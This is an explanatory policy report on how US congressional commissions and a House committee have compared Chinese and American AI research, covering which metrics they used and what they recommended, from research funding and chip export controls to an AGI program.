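# How US Commissions and Congress Have Read the Comparison of Chinese and American AI Research

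## The three bodies and the measures they can choose from

Since 2021, three bodies created by Congress have compared China's research in artificial intelligence (AI) with America's and recommended policies based on the comparison. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was temporary and reported in March 2021. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is permanent and reports every year. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) consists of sitting House members and has published reports on Chinese AI since 2025. The three bodies' proposals range from research funding to export controls, which are US rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. The controls discussed here mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them.

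Whether the comparison can justify such policies depends a good deal on how one measures "AI research". Some measures put China ahead and others put the United States ahead, and the three bodies can choose which to use.

### What the bodies can and cannot do

Congress set up the NSCAI through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the NSCAI's *Final Report*, its task was to advise the president and Congress on advancing AI for the country's security and defense. Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. They came from technology companies, universities and the national security establishment, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. Its recommendations were not binding, but it supplied draft bills and executive orders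 that made them easier to adopt. By its own count, given in ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*, more than 19 of them went into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The NSCAI dissolved in October 2021, and its staff carried on in a new think tank backed by Schmidt, according to *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021).

The USCC is older and has no end date. Congress created it in October 2000 as a legislative-branch commission, and the party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members for two-year terms. Its mandate, which accompanies its *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), is to investigate what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security and to recommend laws or administrative action "where appropriate". Congress and the executive branch don't have to follow the recommendations.

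The Select Committee's members are legislators, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), which founded the committee, gives it no legislative jurisdiction and bars it from taking legislative action on any bill. Its "sole authority" is to investigate and to submit policy recommendations, which it must pass to the standing committees that handle bills. The Speaker appoints up to 16 members, at most seven of them after consulting the minority leader. The committee may hold hearings, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Rules of the Select Committee* provide for subpoenas. Its members can still introduce bills and vote on them as ordinary representatives.

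The Select Committee also exists for only one Congress at a time. The 2023 resolution required all its reports by the end of 2024, and the House re-established it in January 2025. The 2023 resolution told the committee to investigate the "status" of the Chinese Communist Party's advances in technology, security and the economy, and of its rivalry with the United States. The renewed mandate, as quoted in *House rules package to renew China select committee* (Livesay, 2025), calls for recommendations "to counter" the party's threats, so the committee now starts from the premise that there is a threat. Congress asked all three bodies for advice on security and competition rather than a neutral ranking of the two research systems, and they use the ranking to support that advice.

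### Counting papers and citations

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that no single formula determines who is winning in AI. Publication measures, the oldest option, compare countries by their research papers.

A count of papers measures how much research a country produces, not how good it is, and the counts themselves differ between studies. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, analyzed 60 years of abstracts from the database Scopus and found that China's growth slowed once it had caught up with the United States. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University, used the same database and put China well ahead by 2019, with 22.4 percent of the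 world's peer-reviewed AI papers to the United States' 14.6 percent. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) puts the United States ahead by 17,760 papers, or 14 percent. That lead shrinks to 2.5 percent when only papers written within a single country are counted. The three counts cover different periods and define AI differently, so a reader who saw only one would misjudge how certain the comparison is.

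Citation share is a country's portion of all citations to AI papers. It is meant to measure influence, on the assumption that researchers cite work they have used. But a country can raise its share by publishing more, and researchers everywhere cite their compatriots. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* reports that Chinese AI papers get at most half of their citations from abroad, while American papers get more than half. This is weaker evidence against the quality of Chinese research than it may seem, because a very large research community will produce many domestic citations even without favoritism.

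Analysts who want to exclude minor papers count only the most cited ones, as CSET did in a 2021 study of the top 5 percent of AI papers. Chinese researchers produced half as many of these papers as Americans did in 2010 and an equal number by 2019. The result depends on the cutoff. *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, a later CSET update, used the top 10 percent and a new method of identifying AI papers, and showed that China had already passed the United States in 2016. Joint papers also complicate the comparison, because CSET credits each one in full to both countries. In 2019 they made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI output.

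The choice of method can even change which country ranks first. For the years 2018 to 2022, CSET found that the United States had produced more of the highly cited papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which used a different database, searched by keyword and split credit for joint papers, found that China had produced more.

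Analysts can also filter papers by venue. AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few selective conferences, so a paper there has passed a demanding review, and analysts need not wait years for citations to build up. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 such conferences grew from 13 to 31 percent between 2010 and 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. Analysts also use conference author lists to locate talent. For *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), the think tank MacroPolo built a dataset of researchers from the papers at NeurIPS 2018, one of the field's leading conferences. Knowing where leading researchers work helps analysts judge who will produce the next results, which a count of past papers cannot do. But analysts must decide whether to classify people who trained in Beijing and work in California as Chinese talent, based on origin, or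 American talent, based on workplace.

All of these measures miss unpublished research. CSET notes this limitation for fields that militaries or companies dominate, and companies now dominate AI.

### Counting models, chips and money

The alternative is to count the AI systems themselves. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it picks because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. The number of entries per country shows where significant systems come from, but it depends on Epoch's judgment and gives a world-leading model the same weight as one that is only highly cited.

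The model gap is the difference between the best Chinese and the best American model, measured in test scores or months of delay. A common source is the Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Voters don't always prefer the correct answer, and may favor longer answers or a certain style. Critics also argue that companies can test several variants of a model and show only the best.

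Compute (the computing power available to train and run models) and investment are inputs. They limit what a country's developers can attempt but don't show how well developers use them. Companies also often keep secret how much compute they have.

### 2020: two answers from one report

The 2021 AI Index, published in the same month as the NSCAI's final report, shows how much the comparison can depend on the measure. In 2020 China passed the United States for the first time in share of AI journal citations, with 20.7 percent against 19.8. But the United States led in citations of conference papers, with 40.1 percent against China's 11.8.

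In an article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes the Index, then deputy director Michael Sellitto called the journal result "a qualitative improvement" but said the overall story was "not entirely clear". The Index's own numbers give some reason to doubt the first remark. China had 18.0 percent of the journal papers that year and the United States 12.3 percent. Given the citation shares, an American journal paper drew roughly 40 percent more citations than a Chinese one, so China overtook the United States by publishing more papers. An American conference paper drew more than two and a half times as many citations as a Chinese one, though the conference data for 2020 were incomplete. Both comparisons are rough because citations in a given year also go to older papers.

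An adviser in 2021 could therefore have cited a sound source to say either that China had overtaken the United States in AI research or that it was far behind.

### The figures in 2026

The table gives the main comparisons from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of AI citations | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
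| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Arena score of the best model | March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

China leads in the number of papers and citations, and the United States leads on every other measure. The margins range from slight to very large, and several of the numbers need careful interpretation.

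The publication shares look low because Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3 percent of the papers to any country. Without those papers, China's share rises to about 29 percent and the American share to 12. China's adjusted share is closer to the one in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which was 23.7 percent in 2021 and has grown since. Stanford HAI's data also cover only papers in English. China clearly leads in volume, though the exact size of its lead is uncertain. If the gaps in the data affect both countries alike, American papers still receive about one and a half times as many citations each as Chinese papers.

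Among the 100 most cited papers, the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41, narrowing the gap from 31 papers to five. The trend over four years is more informative than the latest gap, because a few papers can change such small counts considerably (Australia went from two to 14 in a single year) and the list can still change as citations accumulate.

The fall in industry's contribution to the top 100, from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024, matters more to anyone using these papers to measure national power. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Publication measures now mostly describe university science, while the strongest systems come from companies that disclose less and less. China leads in papers, but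 that lead is poor evidence about which country has the better models.

The Arena score is a more direct measure for that question. Stanford HAI puts the American lead in March 2026 at 39 points, or 2.7 percent. The percentage has been widely repeated but means rather little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the same lead to 1.6 percent. Under the usual chess formula, the expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. A 39-point lead gives 0.56, so users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. This small edge in user preference does not show that the two models are equally close on hard scientific or military tasks, which few Arena users set. In February 2025 the gap was only five points, though Stanford HAI writes in one place that the Chinese company DeepSeek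 trailed and in another that it briefly went ahead.

The Index does not properly compare the two countries on talent or compute. Its 2025 data count 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States but omit China. The number moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, but this figure does not measure how many advanced chips they contain. American models appear to use more training compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI says it cannot fully substantiate this because the American developers do not report the figures.

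Private investment shows the widest gap, 23 to one. The figure covers venture capital and similar financing for AI companies, so it omits Chinese state funding and what established firms spend on their own data centers. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn returns and serve its priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors have put $757.3 billion into American AI companies since 2013 and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones. Adding the guidance funds to the Chinese total would cut the American advantage from nearly six to one to about 2.4 to one, although the periods do not match and the comparison excludes American public money.

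## The National Security Commission on AI, 2021: a lead that could be lost within a decade

In March 2021 the NSCAI told Congress that the United States still led the world in AI but could lose that lead by about 2030. In the executive summary of its final report, the NSCAI wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take over within a decade "if current trends do not change". It was more cautious in chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, where it wrote that the leading indexes generally placed the United States ahead, that the gap was closing quickly, and that China had "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade.

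The boldest version came in the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". Two months earlier, in the NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), the commissioners had called China a peer only in "some areas of research and applications". The letter offers no new evidence for the change from "some" to "many".

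### The evidence behind the judgement

Chapter 9 of the January draft is almost word for word the same as the final version, so the draft's detailed notes are a good record of what the commissioners relied on. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an article Schmidt had written in August 2020 with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, was the only source they cited for the statement that China was already a peer. They cited it again for the statement that China could overtake the United States, along with a CNBC story and an MIT Technology Review story about a forecast from the Allen Institute for AI. The Commission thus cited its own chairman's opinion as support for its central judgement.

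The commissioners had broader support for saying that America was ahead. They cited the Global AI Index of the British news company Tortoise Media, two surveys of AI talent and a seminar at MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

The commission noted that China submitted the most papers and had the most accepted at the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of AI, citing Stanford's AI Index. It went into much more detail on talent. The number of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from Chinese universities rose 360 percent between 2000 and 2014, compared with 54 percent in the United States, according to the US National Science Board. The number of American-born students in AI doctoral programs had not grown since 1990. Chinese researchers made up about 29 percent of the world's top tier in deep learning, the method behind most recent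 progress in AI, according to MacroPolo's count of authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference.

The commissioners cited a Defense Department estimate that only 8 percent of semiconductor manufacturing would be in the United States by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s. They also cited a Council on Foreign Relations finding that federal spending on all research and development had fallen from a peak above 2 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018. They described Chinese state funding as "significant" but gave no amount in the text. The executive summary contains no patent counts and treats intellectual property mainly as a problem of unclear American law.

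In the chapters on strategy and talent, the commissioners didn't reject any of these measures, but they gave them very unequal weight. They gave papers one sentence but called talent "the most essential requirement", because people create everything else that AI needs. They also expected the advantage to go to whoever first turned research into applications, which is a reason to discount publication measures. They used the comparison to judge how urgent the matter was, but wrote that China's progress would not concern them on security grounds if the country were not run by an authoritarian government that threatened American interests.

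MacroPolo's 29 percent counts Chinese researchers wherever they live. Tech Monitor reports from the same tracker that 56 percent of this group worked in the United States and 34 percent in China. Chinese researchers working in China therefore made up about 10 percent of the world's top tier, and those working in the United States about 16 percent. The commissioners' figures on international students can't be right as stated. According to the draft, 39 percent of international students in 2018 turned down American universities to study at home and 59 percent to study in another country, which would mean that almost none came to the United States.

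### The Allen Institute's forecast

In March 2019 Cady and Etzioni predicted in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* that China would pass the United States in the most cited 50 percent of AI papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent in 2025.

They took more than two million AI papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly literature, and ranked each year's papers by citations. They counted how many of the top papers had an author at an American or a Chinese institution. In the top 10 percent, the American share fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5 percent. To get their dates, they fitted a line to the last five years of data for each country and extended the lines until they met.

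Five years is a short period from which to predict the next seven. The data for the last year, 2018, were also the least reliable, because that year's papers had had little time to collect citations by February 2019, the date of the database version that Cady and Etzioni used. Their rule for assigning countries was also rough. It counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, which left out government laboratories and the Allen Institute itself. It also counted Chinese companies with a .com address as American, but this mattered little because fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had such an affiliation.

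The NSCAI used the forecast but didn't depend on it. The commissioners cited it, along with the news story, in a note to their sentence on papers, where they mentioned only the 2025 date. Their own claim covered a longer period and AI innovation as a whole. At least one commissioner seems to have thought America's lead at the top of the field was safe. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, told House subcommittees that month that the Chinese knew they could not compete with "our top 1%" in AI, according to The Washington Times (2021).

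Cady and Etzioni were right about the direction. Their date for the top 10 percent of papers may have been too late, since CSET's later count shows China passing the United States in 2016. Their forecast for the top 1 percent is harder to judge. The United States was still slightly ahead on Stanford's list of the 100 most cited papers of 2024, but that is a far smaller group than the top 1 percent, which already came to more than 1,400 AI papers for 2018.

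Louie's confidence has held up less well. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that 35 percent of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers came from the United States in 2019 and 10 percent from China. By 2022 the American share had fallen seven points and the Chinese share had risen 16, leaving the two countries almost level.

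### From the evidence to the recommendations

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and called it "a modest down payment". The sum appears to combine two annual targets that the American Institute of Physics lists in its account of the report: $32 billion for non-defense research by 2026 and $8 billion for defense research by 2025. The commissioners wanted Congress to reach the non-defense target by doubling that budget every year, which implies a budget of about $1 billion in 2021.

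Both targets rest on American benchmarks rather than a comparison with China. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding* explains that the increase would have brought AI close to what the government spends on biomedical research, and that the commissioners wanted federal research spending as a whole to reach at least 1 percent of GDP. These benchmarks support the view that Washington was spending little by its own standards, but they can't show that $32 billion was the amount needed to stay ahead. Part of the money was to go through a new National Technology Foundation. The NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) argues that the foundation was needed because no federal body gave applied research and engineering enough money and attention.

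The national research infrastructure was meant to give researchers shared cloud computing, training data and test sites. In proposing it, the commissioners relied on a 2020 study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who found that start-ups and non-elite universities struggled to pay for the computing power that advanced work requires. This gap is within the United States, so it would justify the proposal regardless of what China did.

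The commission's proposals on immigration and education are the most closely tied to the comparison. Its draft proposed green cards for foreign students who earn STEM doctorates in America and a doubling of employment-based green cards from 140,000 a year, of which fewer than half go to workers. It also proposed a second National Defense Education Act, modeled on the one Congress passed after Sputnik. Visas could work quickly, while schools would take years to produce researchers, and the commissioners argued that every Chinese scientist who settled in America would also slow China down. MacroPolo's data fit this reasoning, because if more than half of China's best researchers already work in the United States, keeping them is worth a great deal.

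The NSCAI based its proposal for a Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president, on a comparison of the two governments. China's 2017 plan set goals and deadlines for leading the world in AI by 2030, while in Washington several White House councils shared responsibility for AI and none was in charge. But the commissioners gave little evidence that the plan had caused China's progress. Cady and Etzioni found that the rise in influential Chinese research began more than a decade before the plan, which suggests that central strategy mattered less than the NSCAI assumed.

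On chips, the commissioners recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China and spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American manufacturing. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles of water away from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. Their argument is about a vulnerable supplier rather than Chinese skill, so it supports building factories in America but does not explain the aim of a two-generation lead. That lead also depends on how fast China advances, and the executive summary gives no calculation for it.

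The commissioners proposed several protective measures: export controls on advanced chip-making equipment, coordinated with allies; closer screening of foreign investment; and more help for universities in assessing risky partnerships. Their evidence concerned espionage and technology transfer, and much of it came from a hearing the USCC held in June 2019. This evidence is a sounder basis for protection than any ranking, because theft matters whichever country leads.

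### Why the Commission wanted to keep working with China

The commissioners rejected a general break with Chinese science. They wrote that ties between researchers in the two countries were "often mutually beneficial" and that cutting them would deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains, customers and capital. They proposed "targeted disentanglement" in sectors critical to security and a regular dialogue with Beijing on technology, partly to find joint projects on problems such as climate change.

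The commissioners applied the same reasoning to immigration restrictions, which they called "far too blunt a tool" against technology transfer and said could make matters worse. If American companies could not bring Chinese researchers to California, they would open more laboratories in China, where know-how is harder to protect. The commissioners did want stricter visa vetting to prevent "problematic research collaborations", but they meant it for particular risks. Their case against restricting immigration was probably the best-supported part of the strategy, given how many leading researchers in America were Chinese.

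### Objections

The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* attacked the report as a return to the Cold War. It predicted that money for medicine and climate policy would go to the military and that universities would force out scholars with even slight links to China. Forcing out those scholars would run against what the commissioners asked for, but others could easily use a warning this strong to justify harsher measures than the commissioners proposed.

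The charge that the commission fed an arms race is harder to dismiss. The commissioners wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest. They argued that human operators could not defend against AI-enabled attacks without AI of their own. To limit the danger, they proposed talks with rivals about AI in crises and a public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Their case for racing assumes that China would not slow down if America did, and comparing research output can't test that assumption. The privacy group EPIC made a related complaint in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), that the commissioners had proposed audits and impact assessments but no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact.

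Critics could also point to the commission's membership. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) names Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon among the commissioners. All three companies sell cloud computing, which both the Pentagon and the proposed research infrastructure would need in large amounts.

The commissioners answered that they had worked in the open, and the NSCAI's *Preface* lists five public meetings and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. Schmidt and Work added that the business leaders were the most frustrated with the government's slowness, because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. Openness lets outsiders check for bias but doesn't remove it. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners also warned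 that the concentration of AI in a few firms threatened American competitiveness, which is some evidence against simple self-interest. Still, a public program that buys computing time for universities would help those same firms.

### What became of the proposals

The research budget never came close to the target. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts non-defense spending on AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion the commissioners had wanted by then. According to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, this spending had been flat for four years.

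American companies kept their lead in models anyway, with private investment of more than $109 billion in 2024. The commissioners seem to have overestimated how much that lead depended on federal research money. They may have been right about universities, which are still short of computing power.

In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, the closest match to the NSCAI's program. The act provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had suggested. It also authorized large budget increases for the science agencies. But an authorization only sets a ceiling on spending, and the Atlantic Council notes that Congress later appropriated far less.

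The shared infrastructure, later called the national AI research resource, advanced more slowly. In 2023, a task force ordered by Congress asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 that relied partly on computing time donated by companies.

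The immigration proposals were the least successful, although the evidence for them was the strongest. The House voted in 2022 to exempt foreign STEM doctorates from the green-card limits, but negotiators left the provision out of the CHIPS and Science Act. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of AI-relevant graduates was growing faster in China than in the United States, and far fewer AI researchers now move to America than in 2017. President Biden did not create the Technology Competitiveness Council.

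Export controls went further than the executive summary had proposed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, before the main allied suppliers had agreed to join. In April 2026 the China analyst Kyle Chan told the Select Committee that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, were short of compute because of the controls and because they had less capital. The two causes are hard to separate. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, so Chinese companies would probably have less compute than their American rivals even if they could buy any chip.

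## The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission: from the AGI proposal to the AI stack

The NSCAI wanted more money for AI research in general. In November 2024 the USCC went much further and urged Congress to race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners define as systems that match or surpass people across all cognitive domains. Since then they have changed their measures and turned to enforcing export controls, to Chinese factories and data, and to the AI stack. The stack is the set of layers AI depends on, from chip-making equipment and chips through software and models to applications.

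### The 2024 comparison

The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, chapter 3 of the 2024 report, covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The commissioners found the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, with China clearly ahead in batteries and electric vehicles. In AI, they put the United States ahead on chips, compute, cloud services and models, but gave each country some advantages on data. The table shows some of their figures.

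| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending in all fields, 2021 | $806 billion | $667.6 billion |
| Three largest cloud providers' share of the world market | 67% | 8% |
| Programmers using the leading chip designer's AI software | 4 million (Nvidia) | 1.8 million (Huawei) |
| Share of the world's large language models, September 2023 | 50% | 40% |
| Data generated in 2025 (forecast, in trillions of gigabytes) | 30.6 | 48.6 |

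The commissioners' case is strongest on chips. They cited an ITIF estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind the leading manufacturers in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. China made only about 1 percent of the lithography tools it used, the machines that print circuits onto silicon, even though the state had put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014. Huawei said its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models, but the A100 dates from 2020. The commissioners concluded that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on its own with current technology. They also noted that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the chips the commercial market needs, so a shortage that slows Chinese companies may hardly affect the Chinese military.

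The commissioners had no direct comparison of total compute. China's industry ministry ranked the country second to the United States in October 2023 but gave no figure for American capacity. The commissioners inferred the American lead from expert opinion and from the tens or hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that OpenAI, Google and Meta were installing. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the size of the lead.

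The Commission relied mostly on what people in the industry had told reporters to judge the gap between Chinese and American models. More than a dozen insiders and engineers interviewed by The New York Times in February 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and in April Alibaba's chairman put them two years behind. By June some analysts thought the best models from Baidu and Zhipu had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. The table's count of language models is little help in judging the gap, since Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many and was wasting computing power on them. The estimates also dated quickly, as DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, two months after the report came out.

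The commissioners made almost no use of publication measures. In the background to the chapter, they wrote one sentence on the subject, saying that China had increased its research and patent output but still struggled to turn it into groundbreaking innovations and economic benefits. They were probably right to give papers little weight, but leaving out a measure on which China leads makes the American lead look more complete.

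### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In the chapter's first recommendation, the commissioners asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. To do this, they said, Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, among others, and fund those contracts. It should also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating.

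Multiyear contracts let an agency commit beyond a single budget year, so a company can build a data center knowing it has a customer. A DX rating is the higher of two priority ratings for defense orders. American suppliers normally have to accept DX orders and fill them before lower-rated and commercial orders. The project could therefore get servers or electrical equipment sooner. The rating would help less with the most advanced AI chips, the scarcest item, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them and American priority ratings don't bind factories in Taiwan.

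The commissioners gave no budget and didn't show that American companies lacked money or chips. They listed the companies' preferential access to compute among the reasons for American dominance, which suggests the opposite. They also blamed some of China's difficulties on the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation, which weakens their case for a state-directed program. The program might avoid those inefficiencies by contracting the work to private companies, but it's unclear what those companies would do with public money that they weren't already doing with their own.

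### Is China racing to AGI?

The chapter contains hardly any evidence that China is also trying to reach AGI, as the word "racing" implies. AGI appears in the recommendation but not in the commissioners' discussion of chips, compute, cloud services and models. They described China's 2017 AI plan and its 2024 "AI+" initiative, which aims to work digital technology into the rest of the economy. Both plans are ambitious, but the commissioners don't describe either as an attempt to match the human mind. One state-built model in the chapter is a chatbot based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, which takes its answers from a fixed pool of official documents.

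Soon after publication, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that there was little evidence that China was racing toward AGI. Judging by the chapter's contents, he was right. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously, but his statement doesn't supply the evidence missing from the report.

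Most of the better evidence that has since appeared points the other way. Chan told the Select Committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". A month earlier, the USCC had published *Two Loops*, a paper by its analyst Luong (2026). Luong explains that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but in Chinese policy documents it means AI with broad abilities across many fields, and the goals attached to it are practical, such as higher productivity in manufacturing. An American reader who took every use of the term to mean AGI would mistake documents about industrial policy for evidence of a national race to build AGI.

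This doesn't settle the matter, because companies can have aims that their government doesn't share. DeepSeek has said that it is working toward AGI. Policymakers in Beijing could also change their minds once AGI looked close. There is also a case for the American program even if China isn't racing, since the first country to build AGI might gain a lasting advantage. The commissioners came close to this argument when they wrote that a lead in technologies with "first mover advantages" would tip the balance of power. But they didn't show that AGI is such a technology, or how long the advantage would last. They also didn't discuss whether announcing a race might persuade China to join it.

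### What Washington did with the proposal

Congress did not set up the proposed AGI program in 2025. It took a far smaller step in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, requiring the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI.

The executive branch's Genesis Mission resembles the proposal more closely. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and to train AI models that speed up research in fields like biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. It does not make AGI a goal or require a DX rating for AI suppliers, and the work depends on congressional appropriations. The Genesis Mission therefore borrows the commission's comparison but has a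 different purpose, which is to use AI in science. It is arguably closer to the shared research infrastructure that the NSCAI wanted in 2021.

### 2025: enforcement, quantum technology and factories

In their 2025 report, the commissioners focused more on protecting the American lead. The first recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to create a single agency for economic statecraft. It would combine several offices, including the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office and the State Department office that helps other countries with export controls. The commissioners justified the merger by citing China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American export controls and sanctions.

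Their 2024 chapter already contained good evidence of such evasion. It described how iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company on an American blacklist, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips, and how a company in Australia set up a cloud service with Nvidia's newer H100 chips partly to serve Chinese customers. In both cases the customers used the chips remotely and no chip entered China, so the export controls might not apply. The commissioners wrote that no comprehensive legal authority existed to restrict such services, but none of the chapter's recommendations would have created one. A merged agency could detect and punish evasion faster, but it would not by itself make remote access illegal.

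The commissioners also asked for a large national effort in quantum technology. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), they argued that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy and enable breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine. A year earlier, they had likewise argued that a lead in AGI would be decisive. The argument fits quantum computing somewhat better, because a large enough quantum computer is known to be able to break some common forms of encryption, while the powers of an AGI are conjecture.

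The 2025 report's discussion of manufacturing influenced the commission's later work on AI more than any other part of the report. The commissioners described "interlocking innovation flywheels" in Chinese industry, meaning that progress in one sector, such as batteries, makes progress easier in neighboring ones, such as cars and robots. On this view, a country's factories are part of its research capacity, and neither paper counts nor model test scores would measure their contribution.

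### *Two Loops*: counting users and factories

Luong applied this idea to AI in March 2026. Her paper is staff research rather than a finding of the twelve commissioners, but it is the fullest statement of the commission's newer way of comparing the two countries. She starts from the fact that most Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt because their weights, the parameters learned in training, are public. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their models' weights secret.

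She describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a free or cheap model attracts users around the world, some of them improve it, and the better versions attract more users. In the physical loop, Chinese companies use cheap models in factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce data about the physical world that no one can collect from the internet. Developers then use the data to train better models for industry.

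Her main evidence for the digital loop is that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. No other family of models had as many. Price helps explain the appeal of Chinese models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Both scored 47 on the same index of model ability.

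A count of derivatives shows that many people find a model useful to build on. It is a weaker measure of influence than it appears, because a slightly compressed copy counts as much as a major improvement, and many derivatives may have few users. The feedback is also weaker than the word "loop" implies. When a company in Ohio downloads a Qwen model and runs it on its own machines, Alibaba receives no money or data from it. Alibaba and American laboratories can both learn from improvements that others publish.

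Luong still found the United States ahead on the usual measures. xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, according to estimates in her paper. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud companies. Another estimate she cites puts Chinese spending at $98 billion, which would cut the ratio from almost nine to one to less than four to one. She argued that ever larger models were bringing diminishing returns, but the American companies evidently disagreed, as analysts expected the same four to spend more than $400 billion in 2026.

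Luong's comparison of training data is less convincing. She says the United States leads because Nvidia trained one model on 9,000 trillion tokens, while Qwen3-Max used 36 trillion. But the Nvidia model learns from video, which produces enormous numbers of tokens, and Luong calls it an outlier. The figures can't show which country has more data for training language models.

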